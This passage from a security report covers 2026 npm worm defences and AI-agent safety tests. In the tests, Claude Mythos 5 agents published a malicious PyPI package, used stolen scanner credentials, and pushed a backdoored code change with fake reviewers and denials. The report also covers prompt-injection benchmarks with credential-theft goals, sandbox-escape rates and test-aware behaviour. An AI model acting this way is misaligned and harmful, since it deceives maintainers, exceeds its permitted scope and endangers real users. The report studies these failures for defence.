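Short-lived credentials have a more mixed record. Trusted publishing replaces the permanent token with a temporary credential for each release, and GitHub calls removing permanent credentials from build systems the most useful step a project can take. But TanStack was compromised even though it said nobody had stolen its npm tokens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. The attackers instead took the temporary credential while it was valid and used it within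 six minutes. They also published through the legitimate trusted-publishing process at Red Hat.

Making credentials expire quickly limits their later use if they are stolen, but it doesn't protect a build system that the attacker already controls. The suspected reuse of May's credentials against Microsoft shows why short lifetimes are still worthwhile.

Signed build records, also called provenance, failed in a similar way. They identify the source repository and build process that produced a package. The malicious Red Hat packages carried authentic signatures because they came from Red Hat's real build process. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that a worm that hit the Tensorlake package on 8 October could generate valid records for its own releases.

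A valid record therefore isn't evidence that code is harmless. It can still expose a simpler attack, such as a release from somebody's laptop when every earlier version came from the project's build system. It also helps investigators find the build that went wrong.

Human review only works if the code can't run or reach users before the review. In the TanStack attack, the automation ran the proposed change before review. The attackers then replaced it so that the page showed no changes, as SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* recounts. At Red Hat, attackers pushed commits in a way that bypassed peer review, according to Deepwatch. These cases are weak evidence of how well reviewers spot malicious code, because the reviewers never had a fair chance to examine it.

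In June, GitHub changed its defaults so that its standard tool for fetching code no longer fetches code from outside contributors in the riskiest kinds of automated job, and less trusted jobs can no longer alter the shared cache. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack turned off its caches and the risky trigger, and planned to require designated reviewers for changes to its build files.

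A sensible division would let the date agent commit to a separate branch but not merge, publish, or edit build files or its own settings. A person should hold the rights withheld from the agent, under credentials it cannot access. This would also limit an agent that started an attack itself.

### Controls on installing

A waiting period gives other people time to find a malicious release. Since July, GitHub's dependency update tool, Dependabot, has waited until a version is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. Dataminr supports such delays because researchers found most malicious packages in recent campaigns within hours. Waiting three days would very likely have protected a project from the Mini Shai-Hulud and Red Hat releases.

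By Phoenix Security's dates, Socket reported the TrapDoor campaign five days after its first package appeared, so a three-day wait would have let that package through. Dependabot's delay also covers only the updates Dependabot proposes. An agent that runs an install command itself may get a version published minutes earlier, so the team needs a similar delay in the package manager or in a private registry that the agent must use.

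Turning off install scripts removes the quickest way for a worm to run. Red Hat strips these scripts from packages before deploying its web console, but it released no new version during the attack, so the attack didn't test this defence. Dataminr describes a Miasma variant that used a build file to run code during installation and bypassed some checks for install scripts.

The new npm default has not ended the problem. In August, after npm version 12 had turned install scripts off, the ChainDrop worm infected packages with over two billion monthly installations. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 400 infected packages, whereas the security company Aikido counted over 1,300, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. In October, Trent still described install scripts as the usual first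 step. This suggests that many machines run older versions of npm or allow the scripts, so a tester should check the setting on the agent's actual machine.

Registry scanning is another partial defence. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September, Aikido found an already documented Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases that had got past npm's malware scanning. Some Miasma packages also contained text meant to make a language model refuse to analyse them. If a scanner uses a language model, the team should treat a refusal as an alarm and send the package to a different tool or a person.

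### Revoking stolen credentials

Revoking every exposed credential at once is the usual response to a theft, but with several of these worms it can destroy the victim's files. The Tensorlake worm installed a program that checked whether a stolen GitHub token still worked and deleted the user's home directory if it didn't. Miasma had a similar mechanism.

Cross and Dataminr both warn against revoking tokens while this program is still running, but the thief has working credentials until the tokens are revoked. Shutting down the infected machine and then revoking its tokens from a clean computer should avoid both problems, because the program can't delete anything while the machine is off. The shutdown erases any evidence in memory, and someone must then clean the disk without starting the infected system.

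The investigation also has to cover everything those credentials could change. If the date agent's laptop held a publishing token, the team should check every package that token could release and every repository it could edit, including the agent settings files in them. Otherwise a colleague who opens one of those repositories may start the worm again.

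## Two 2026 tests in which agents tried to plant malicious code in real software

People planned the worm campaigns of 2026, and coding agents at most helped spread the worms. In two safety tests that year, an agent came up with the attack itself. Both agents ran on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and were trying to finish a hacking exercise.

The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the tester hides a piece of secret information, the flag, in a made-up network, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Both tests ran without cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking in the public product. Testers often turn these off to find out the most a model could do for an attacker.

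### A malicious package on PyPI

Anthropic disclosed the first case on 30 July. Irregular, a company that builds such exercises, had supplied the test environment. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag. But the agent could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

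Inside the fictional network, the agent found instructions for new employees to install a Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, so anyone could register the name, as with the package names that models invent. The agent decided to publish malicious code under that name and wait for its target to install it. Anthropic finds it plausible that the exercise's designers intended this solution but isn't sure.

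The run lasted 1,881 actions. The agent reached the real internet at about action 30 and had settled on its plan by action 70, but it published the package only around action 1,400. It spent most of the time in between trying to open an account. It needed an email address to open the account and a phone number to get the email address, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number.

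Early on, the agent came close to stopping, writing in its reasoning that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates (they were genuine) and because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the setup was staged.

The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that automatically install new packages to check them. One company's scanner exposed its credentials to the malicious code. The agent used them to get into that company's live database and keep looking for its flag, whereas a worm would have used them to publish more packages. The agent was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

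### A proposed change to an open-source project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the second test from 25 to 28 July 2026 to compare two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools.

Willison (2026) describes the most serious run from AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub for words connected with its exercise and found a public project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the test. It opened an account and proposed a change that looked like a bug fix but contained malicious code. It then invented other people to press for the change. One of them claimed to have reviewed the code, and others wrote to the project's two maintainers. The agent also filed a bug report containing a prompt injection aimed at any coding agent that handled it.

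Someone who distrusted the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. After a public warning that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It waited a few minutes before backing up the denial from its second account, so that the support would look independent. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the change.

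AISI found no evidence that any of the runs caused real-world harm. It adds that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions (those beyond the scope of the test) in 10 of its 122 runs. The split between Mythos 5's runs and the rest comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

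| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. The runs also influenced each other. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in one run, a Mythos 5 agent published its own GitHub login so that other agents on the same test could use it. AISI says that later agents found and used what earlier ones had left. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent instead used public internet services to connect its attack tools.

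### The conditions of the tests

| Condition | PyPI case | Open-source case |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into a fictional company | Break into a simulated network |
| Internet access | By mistake, and the prompt said there was none | By design |
| Cyber classifiers | Off | Off |
| Limits stated in the prompt | None on where to look | None specifically against using the open internet or deceiving people |
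| Solvable as set | Unclear | Not in some runs, as far as the agent could tell |

The last row needs context from a comment under Bruce Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. A reader of the technical report explains there that the harder of AISI's two networks sometimes came with the instructions for the easier one, so the task looked impossible. The same prompt told agents not to give up if their first approach failed, so agents with the mismatched instructions were told to persist at a task they had no legitimate way to complete.

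AISI agrees that near-impossible tasks probably make models more likely to break rules. But in some runs the agent had the correct instructions and still targeted real people, so the faulty prompt can't be the only cause.

### Anthropic's first explanation

In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to a "harness and operational failure" and less to the model's alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Anthropic's first reading was that Mythos 5 had acted sensibly on false information. Its prompt ruled out internet access, and hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic website wasn't clear evidence of a real one. The task also called for attacks. Even then, Anthropic said the agent had gone further than the company wanted.

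It also found a related incident somewhat reassuring. A newer, unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system during a similar exercise but stopped when it recognised a real company.

In September, after a longer study, Anthropic withdrew this reading. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on the model's own statements. It now blamed the model's biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and its recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when that could do harm.

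Part of the case for bias comes from comparing the agent's judgments during the PyPI run with those of fresh copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to a fresh copy, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the agent had clearly labelled about 1% of them that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not said either way for the rest.

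The gap makes the bias look somewhat larger than it is. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the evidence looked real, but nobody had asked the agent. The copies also saw the results without the earlier context, which included the statement that there was no internet access. An agent that trusts its prompt should need more convincing.

Suppose the prompt makes an agent 99% sure that everything is simulated, and each sign of the real internet is three times as likely to appear if the internet is real than if it is simulated. After *k* independent signs, the odds that it is real are 3ᵏ to 99. One sign raises the probability from 1% to about 3%, and five raise it to about 71%. In practice, the signs overlap and a good simulation would copy some of them, so five might not be enough. But the agent took hundreds of actions on the real internet, so the prompt is a much better excuse for its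 early mistake than for its failure to reconsider.

### Replaying the PyPI run with altered evidence

Anthropic used resampling to find out what would have stopped the agent. The researchers cut the transcript off at a chosen point, changed something in it, and had the model continue it many times. If changing a piece of evidence alters what the model does, that evidence probably mattered to its decision. Another model graded the continuations. In the longer ones, a Claude model simulated the tool results, so nothing touched the real internet.

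| Change to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added signs of the real internet as it was about to commit to the plan | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but acted against it about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it |
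| Reminded it, in the latest message, to leave alone anything its task didn't name | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Gave no reminder | Never stopped |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the agent had attacked only because it thought the internet was fake, making it doubt that should have made it attack less, but it expressed the doubt and kept attacking. The second row partly favours the model, because a flat statement did turn it away from the real registry.

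The reminder's effect faded quickly. With one turn in between, 55% of replays stopped, and with two turns, 45% did. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity builds momentum that can override an instruction. The same may apply to rules in an AGENTS.md file, which an agent may read once at the start before making hundreds of calls, but the experiment didn't test this.

Anthropic also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask whether the agent's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the agent committed to its plan, the model answered yes up to 88% of the time. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the agent released the package. It rose again to about 40% after the harness compacted the conversation for the second time. The agent hadn't learned anything reassuring, so the decline seems to have come more from its own accumulated reasoning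 than from the evidence.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question described the reply as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite an admitted chance of harm, the model usually took back the admission, and it stopped or scaled down its actions only 7% of the time.

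It is less clear whether the model privately knew the environment was real. Tools that translate its internal activity into words showed signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where its reasoning called the environment simulated. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats their results as only weakly suggestive.

Every replay also starts from a transcript in which Mythos 5 had already begun to misbehave, or was close to it. A model given its own earlier steps may continue them. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what could have stopped this run than about how often the model would misbehave in a fresh one.

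The same method showed that the behavior of Anthropic's research model was less reassuring than the company had thought. When the researchers replayed the moment at which the model had backed off, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. A test that recorded only the original run would have overstated how reliably cautious the model was.

### AISI's causes and its own replays

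AISI's August report lists several causes without singling one out. The agent pursued its goal persistently and used deception to reach it, without being instructed to. The task was hard and sometimes misconfigured. The agent had open internet access, and AISI had no system for monitoring the test in real time. Nobody had specifically told the agent to stay away from real people, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. At that stage, AISI called the evidence about what the agent believed "mixed".

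Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied that last question for AISI. They had the harness compact the transcript, up to just before the agent submitted its malicious change, into a summary. They then inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Finally, they either let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, with invented tool results, or asked it directly whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

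With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every sample. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This seems at odds with Anthropic's finding that a single blunt line stopped the model from using the real registry. The warning's position may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, whereas AISI's edits were inside a long summary of earlier work. The two runs also involved different attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a real operator would usually set scope limits in the prompt, and a model might give those more weight than a summary.

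The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which many human developers keep for their coding assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models made. All of them pointed to the maintainer being simulated, whereas random mistakes would have pointed both ways.

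Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than any other model, but other models also acted against what they said. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would do real harm. That result depends on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch between words and actions in three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

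Only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. So "motivated reasoning", the term Järviniemi and colleagues use, describes only some of the runs, because in many others the visible reasoning contained no argument that could be biased.

### Loopholes in the instructions

AISI published the exact prompt, and Schneier concluded from it that the models "didn't break any rules—they found loopholes in the rules". He compares them to a genie that grants wishes literally. On this view, the main fault is in how people specify tasks, and more capable models will be better at finding gaps in the wording.

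OpenAI said that both of the GPT-5.6 Sol agent's actions used the internet in ways the prompt forbade, according to Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. That appears to conflict with the technical report's statement, quoted by Pinsent Masons, that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what was off limits online. Both could be true if the prompt described the permitted uses without listing the forbidden ones. The disagreement concerns only 2 of the 19 actions.

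The replays test Schneier's view better because they show what happens when somebody closes the loophole. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It had identified the company as real but treated the attack as permitted. In replays, a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the share of runs that touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and an operator's note forbidding access cut it to zero. Evidence that the company was real made no difference. Opus 4.7 behaved much as Schneier describes, and a clearer rule would largely have solved the problem.

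Mythos 5 fits his account less well. A newly stated rule usually stopped it, but often failed a few turns later. A gap in the wording also doesn't easily explain its conduct towards the maintainer, since people don't normally need a written rule against that kind of deception. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the agent invented a reviewer and timed the reviewer's posts to look independent, which Anthropic called "a severe form of dishonesty".

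Willison was more struck by AISI's set-up. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets when they had open internet access and the classifiers were disabled. Those choices explain how the attacks were possible, but not why 17 of the 19 actions came from one model when the other six models had 79 of the 122 runs. Some of the others may have lacked the ability to get that far, but GPT-5.6 Sol was a strong model and misbehaved in one of its 35 runs.

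So something about Mythos 5 itself probably contributed, and Anthropic has a partial explanation. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on deliberately impossible tasks and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Staff found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of the impossible tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 (lower is better). Anthropic still found no single root cause.

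The explanations mostly address different causes of the same attacks. An isolated network would have prevented both attacks whatever the model's faults, and a better-trained model might have stopped even with the connection open. The main disagreement is over Anthropic's July claim that the model's mistake was reasonable, and the replays are strong evidence against that claim.

### Later findings and METR's review

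Newer Claude models attacked less often than older ones when the two organisations tested them in similar situations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether training had improved the models or they had become better at noticing tests. Järviniemi and colleagues think that noticing tests explains part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment. If so, its good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real work. OpenAI's newer model, by contrast, attacked more often than two of its predecessors in simulations described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

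Most of this evidence comes from the model's developer or the organisation that ran the test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is supposed to provide an outside check. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. Neither review seems to have led to a public report by early December 2026. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but the reviewers worked only from that risk report and did not investigate these incidents.

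### How far the cases apply to ordinary use

These tests don't measure how often a coding agent would attack someone during normal work. Both agents had orders to break into something and ran without the filters that come with the public products, whereas the date agent has orders to fix an export function. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. AISI reported no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, but said it could not yet tell how likely the behaviour was in other contexts.

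Neither agent got a backdoor into software that people were already using. One published a new package that only security scanners are thought to have installed, and a maintainer turned the other down. Anthropic found no sign in its own incidents that a model was pursuing a goal beyond its task.

Part of the pattern might still carry over to ordinary agents, because they also get impossible tasks. A password is missing, a server is down, or the tests can't pass without a change the agent isn't allowed to make. Anthropic simulated programming and data tasks that an agent could finish only by crossing its sandbox boundary, and Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs. These simulations were built to provoke the behaviour, but they included no order to attack anyone.

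Giving an agent a way to quit seems to help. In the incident with the research model, the agent's target had shut down partway through. Anthropic replayed that moment with an added instruction that let the agent end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, and the model then quit within four turns every time. In a fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine.

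## Choosing which model to test, and how a small one misleads

Testing a small model can give a false all-clear, because the small model fails partway through an attack, or a false alarm, because it follows instructions that the deployed model would ignore. The attack success rate alone doesn't show either error.

A weaker model in Mythos 5's place might have given up on the PyPI attack when the email provider asked for a phone number. The tester would then have learned very little about Mythos 5.

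### Attacks that an agent starts but can't finish

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often web agents begin an attacker's task and how often they finish it. The tests injected instructions into posts and issues, where any stranger could write, on working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site for software projects. The 21 attack goals included adding the attacker as a project owner and sending an access token to an outside address. Each goal was tested with two user tasks on its site and two kinds of injected text, for a total of 84 tests per agent.

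A language model judged whether the agent had turned to the attacker's task. A program then checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal on the site.

| Model | Turned to the attacker's task | Completed the attack | Completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

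GPT-4o-mini and o1 ran in the same harness, so they make the fairest comparison. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, started the attacker's task in 45 of the 84 tests and never completed it, while o1 started it in 72 and completed it in 14.

To find out where attacks failed, Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand. In nearly half the cases, its first action after reading the injection served the attacker. Sometimes it then returned to the user's task, but often it got confused and clicked on something irrelevant while its reasoning still described the attacker's goal. The researchers concluded that attacks failed more because of the agents' limited ability than because of any weakness in the injected text, which the conference abstract for *WASP* calls "security by incompetence".

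All of these models were out of date by late 2026, so their low completion rates don't predict how current agents would perform. Security that depends on a model failing to complete the task also lasts only until someone gives the agent a better model.

### The arithmetic of long attacks

Suppose an attack takes *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ends the attack. The agent then completes the attack with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 20-step attack about 0.08% of the time. At 95% per step the completion rate is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%.

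The agent also has to obey the injection. If it does so with probability *c*, it completes the attack with probability *c* × *p*ⁿ. For example, a small model might obey 60% of the time and get 70% of steps right, while a large one might obey only 10% of the time but get 99% of steps right.

| Steps in the attack | Small model completes | Large model completes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 10.1% | 9.5% |
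| 6 | 7.1% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 8.2% |

At 20 steps, the large model completes about 170 times as many attacks as the small one, although it obeys a sixth as often. A tester who ran the small model 1,000 times would probably see no completed attacks. With a one-step attack, the small model completes four times as many as the large one. Testing only the small model can therefore overstate the large model's risk from short attacks and understate its risk from long ones.

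In the bug-report attack, the date agent only has to open the settings file and post a reply. Getting a backdoor through review and into a published release takes many more steps, so a small model's failure to do it is much weaker evidence that a larger model would also fail.

The formula is too simple for real agents, which notice some of their mistakes and try again, and may also reconsider an attack halfway through and stop. These effects change the numbers, but small differences in reliability still add up over a long task.

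*Silent Egress* (2026) tested data leaks on a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. It argues that its results may understate the risk from stronger models, which call tools more reliably and follow instructions more closely. It didn't test any stronger models, so this remains a prediction.

### When a zero means that nothing happened

A score of zero can also come from an agent that did very little. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports that attacks on Claude Haiku never succeeded. But the model made no tool calls in 9 of the 20 trials with the injection in the first tool result. Only the other 11, in which it used its tools and didn't follow the injection, are evidence of resistance.

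*Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default prompt, but the transcripts often showed the agent putting off financial actions because it lacked details. Adding an instruction to act without asking for clarification made these delays less common. Agents that companies deploy to work unattended may have a similar instruction, so a test without one could miss attacks.

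Inaction can also make a defence look good. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested several defences on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. One defence, DRIFT, has the agent's own model plan its tool calls and then checks each call against the plan. With DRIFT, no attacks succeeded on four of the models, but those models completed only 4.7% to 9.5% of the users' tasks under attack. *CapLite* labels a zero attack success rate as inaction when an agent completes less than 10% of its tasks both with and without an attack. The cut-off is arbitrary, but it catches the worst cases.

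An agent can have a low attack success rate and still do its work well. In one comparison in *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), attack success rates differed by 44.4 percentage points, while task completion differed by only 0.8. A low attack success rate is much better evidence of safety when the agent completes its tasks than when it fails at both the tasks and the attack.

### INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) compared 19 models on work closer to the date agent's. The benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and deploying software. Each agent could run one command at a time in an isolated container. The researchers planted instructions for 56 attacks in places such as files, settings and command output. The attacks included stealing credentials, adding backdoors and installing poisoned packages.

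A language model read the transcript of each run and judged whether the injection had influenced what the agent did. Separately, a program looked for concrete evidence of the attack, such as a stolen file or a changed credential.

| Model | Runs judged compromised | Runs with evidence of the attack | User's tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65% |
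| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% |

A team that tested GPT-5-Nano as a cheap substitute for GPT-5 would have seen less than a third of the compromises. GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as part of the job and carried them out along with the requested work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only the result would rarely have noticed a problem.

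Lower ability explains only part of this gap. GPT-5-Nano completed about 70% as many ordinary tasks as GPT-5. If lower ability had reduced successful attacks by the same proportion, the judge would have flagged about 18% of GPT-5-Nano's runs. The judge was also supposed to count failed attempts, which should have made the gap even smaller. So GPT-5-Nano probably also obeyed injections less often, perhaps because of differences in training.

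Llama 3.2 3B looks slightly more dangerous than GPT-5 by the judge's verdicts but much less dangerous by the evidence left behind. The researchers read 50 runs on which the two measures disagreed. When only the judge had flagged a run, the agent had usually adopted the attacker's goal but failed to achieve it.

Neither measure is exact. People checked a sample that included many difficult cases and found 60 compromises, 24 of which the judge had missed. The program sometimes mistook an ordinary command for part of an attack. Either error could explain why GPT-5.4 has more runs with evidence than runs judged compromised.

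Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest judged rate, at 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the result as robustness.

### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a competition in which participants could adapt their attacks to each model. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user didn't reveal it.

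Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. More capable models did slightly better, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. They concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability.

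Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded more often on the cheaper models, in 1.3% of attempts on Haiku 4.5 and 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.5% on Opus 4.5. Someone who used Haiku to judge Opus would have overestimated the danger, the opposite of the error with GPT-5-Nano and GPT-5.

The short length of the attacks may be part of the reason. Each scenario started mid-task, just as the agent received the injected text. The agent had a single turn to respond, though it could make several tool calls, so weak models had little chance to lose track of the task. The competition therefore measured mostly whether a model would obey the injected text, while results on *INFUSE* also depended on whether the model could carry out longer work.

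The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. But of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. The Qwen model has 235 billion parameters, so the difference comes from resistance to injection, which doesn't always increase with size.

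A tester who collects attacks that work on an easily fooled model and tries them on the deployed one will probably get a reassuring result, because those attacks were too weak to test it properly. Attacks that beat the most resistant available model make a better test set.

### Comparing sizes within one family

Models from the same family usually have similar training, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of size. Even then, attacks succeed more often on the larger model in some families and less often in others. The table shows the percentage of attacked runs in which the attack succeeded, and "B" means billion parameters.

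| Work | Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3.2 and 3.1 | 29.9% at 3B | 22.0% at 8B |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 18.7% at 12B | 13.8% at 27B |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 | 20.9% at 14B | 25.7% at 32B |
| Xu and colleagues, with Progent | Qwen3 | 3.0% at 1.7B | 14.2% at 32B |
| Xu and colleagues, with Progent | Gemma 4 | 0% at the smallest size | 12.7% at 12B |

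Progent is a defence in which the agent's model writes rules about which tool calls to allow. A team that tested it only on the smallest Gemma 4 model would have seen it block every attack, but with the 12-billion-parameter version it let through about one attack in eight. Attacks on agents without any defence also succeeded more often on larger models, in both of the model families Xu and colleagues tested.

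Larger models could do worse here because they follow injected instructions more often, or because they succeed more often when they do. Xu and colleagues counted only completed attacks, so their figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models with 600 million to 70 billion parameters choose the most relevant document from a small set, where one document contained an instruction to choose it. Larger models were generally easier to manipulate. The task needs no long sequence of actions, so obedience probably accounts for some of the trend. But this is limited evidence about agents, because ranking documents is very different from running an agent.

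The evidence from very small models is more limited. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Small Language Models* compared Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. All three attacks succeeded against the largest model, but only two succeeded against the middle one. However, the models had no tools, and the researcher tried each attack only once on each model, so this difference rests on a single response. The results offer no basis for predicting how models outside this size range would behave.

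### Anthropic's simulated repeat

After the incidents in the previous section, Anthropic tested eight of its models in simulations of similar situations. The first scenario was a hacking exercise with no solution within its stated limits. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a backdoored package, deceiving a person or breaking into a stranger's system. The second scenario was the sandbox test from the previous section, which used ordinary programming and data tasks.

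Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so this compares product tiers. Sonnet is the cheapest of the three, followed by Opus and then Mythos.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
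| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A team that tested Sonnet 5 to save money before deploying Mythos 5 would have seen harmful actions in 12% of runs instead of 82%. In the sandbox scenario, a team that tested Sonnet 4.6 before deploying Mythos 5.1 would have seen attempts to leave the sandbox in 70% of runs instead of 0%. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was the model most likely to make such an attempt, but its chart shows the highest rate for Sonnet 4.6, a model from the cheapest tier, at 70% compared with 59% for Mythos 5.

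Versions within a tier also differ a lot. The rate of harmful actions fell from 82% for Mythos 5 to 33% for Mythos 5.1, a larger change than most of the gaps between tiers.

The percentages are less reliable. An AI auditor ran the simulations and adapted them to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Anthropic has reservations about the exact order of the models for the same reason. In all the harmful runs in the hacking exercise, the model also correctly believed that at least part of the situation was fake. Still, the auditor alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 12% to 82%.

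A third scenario gives clearer evidence that training matters. It gave the models a chance to attack a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Anthropic kept the exploits simple so that the test would measure willingness more than hacking skill. None of the eight models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in task scoring attacked in 38% of runs. The two versions of Opus 4.8 differed in their training, so capability is unlikely to explain the result.

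### Version, settings and harness

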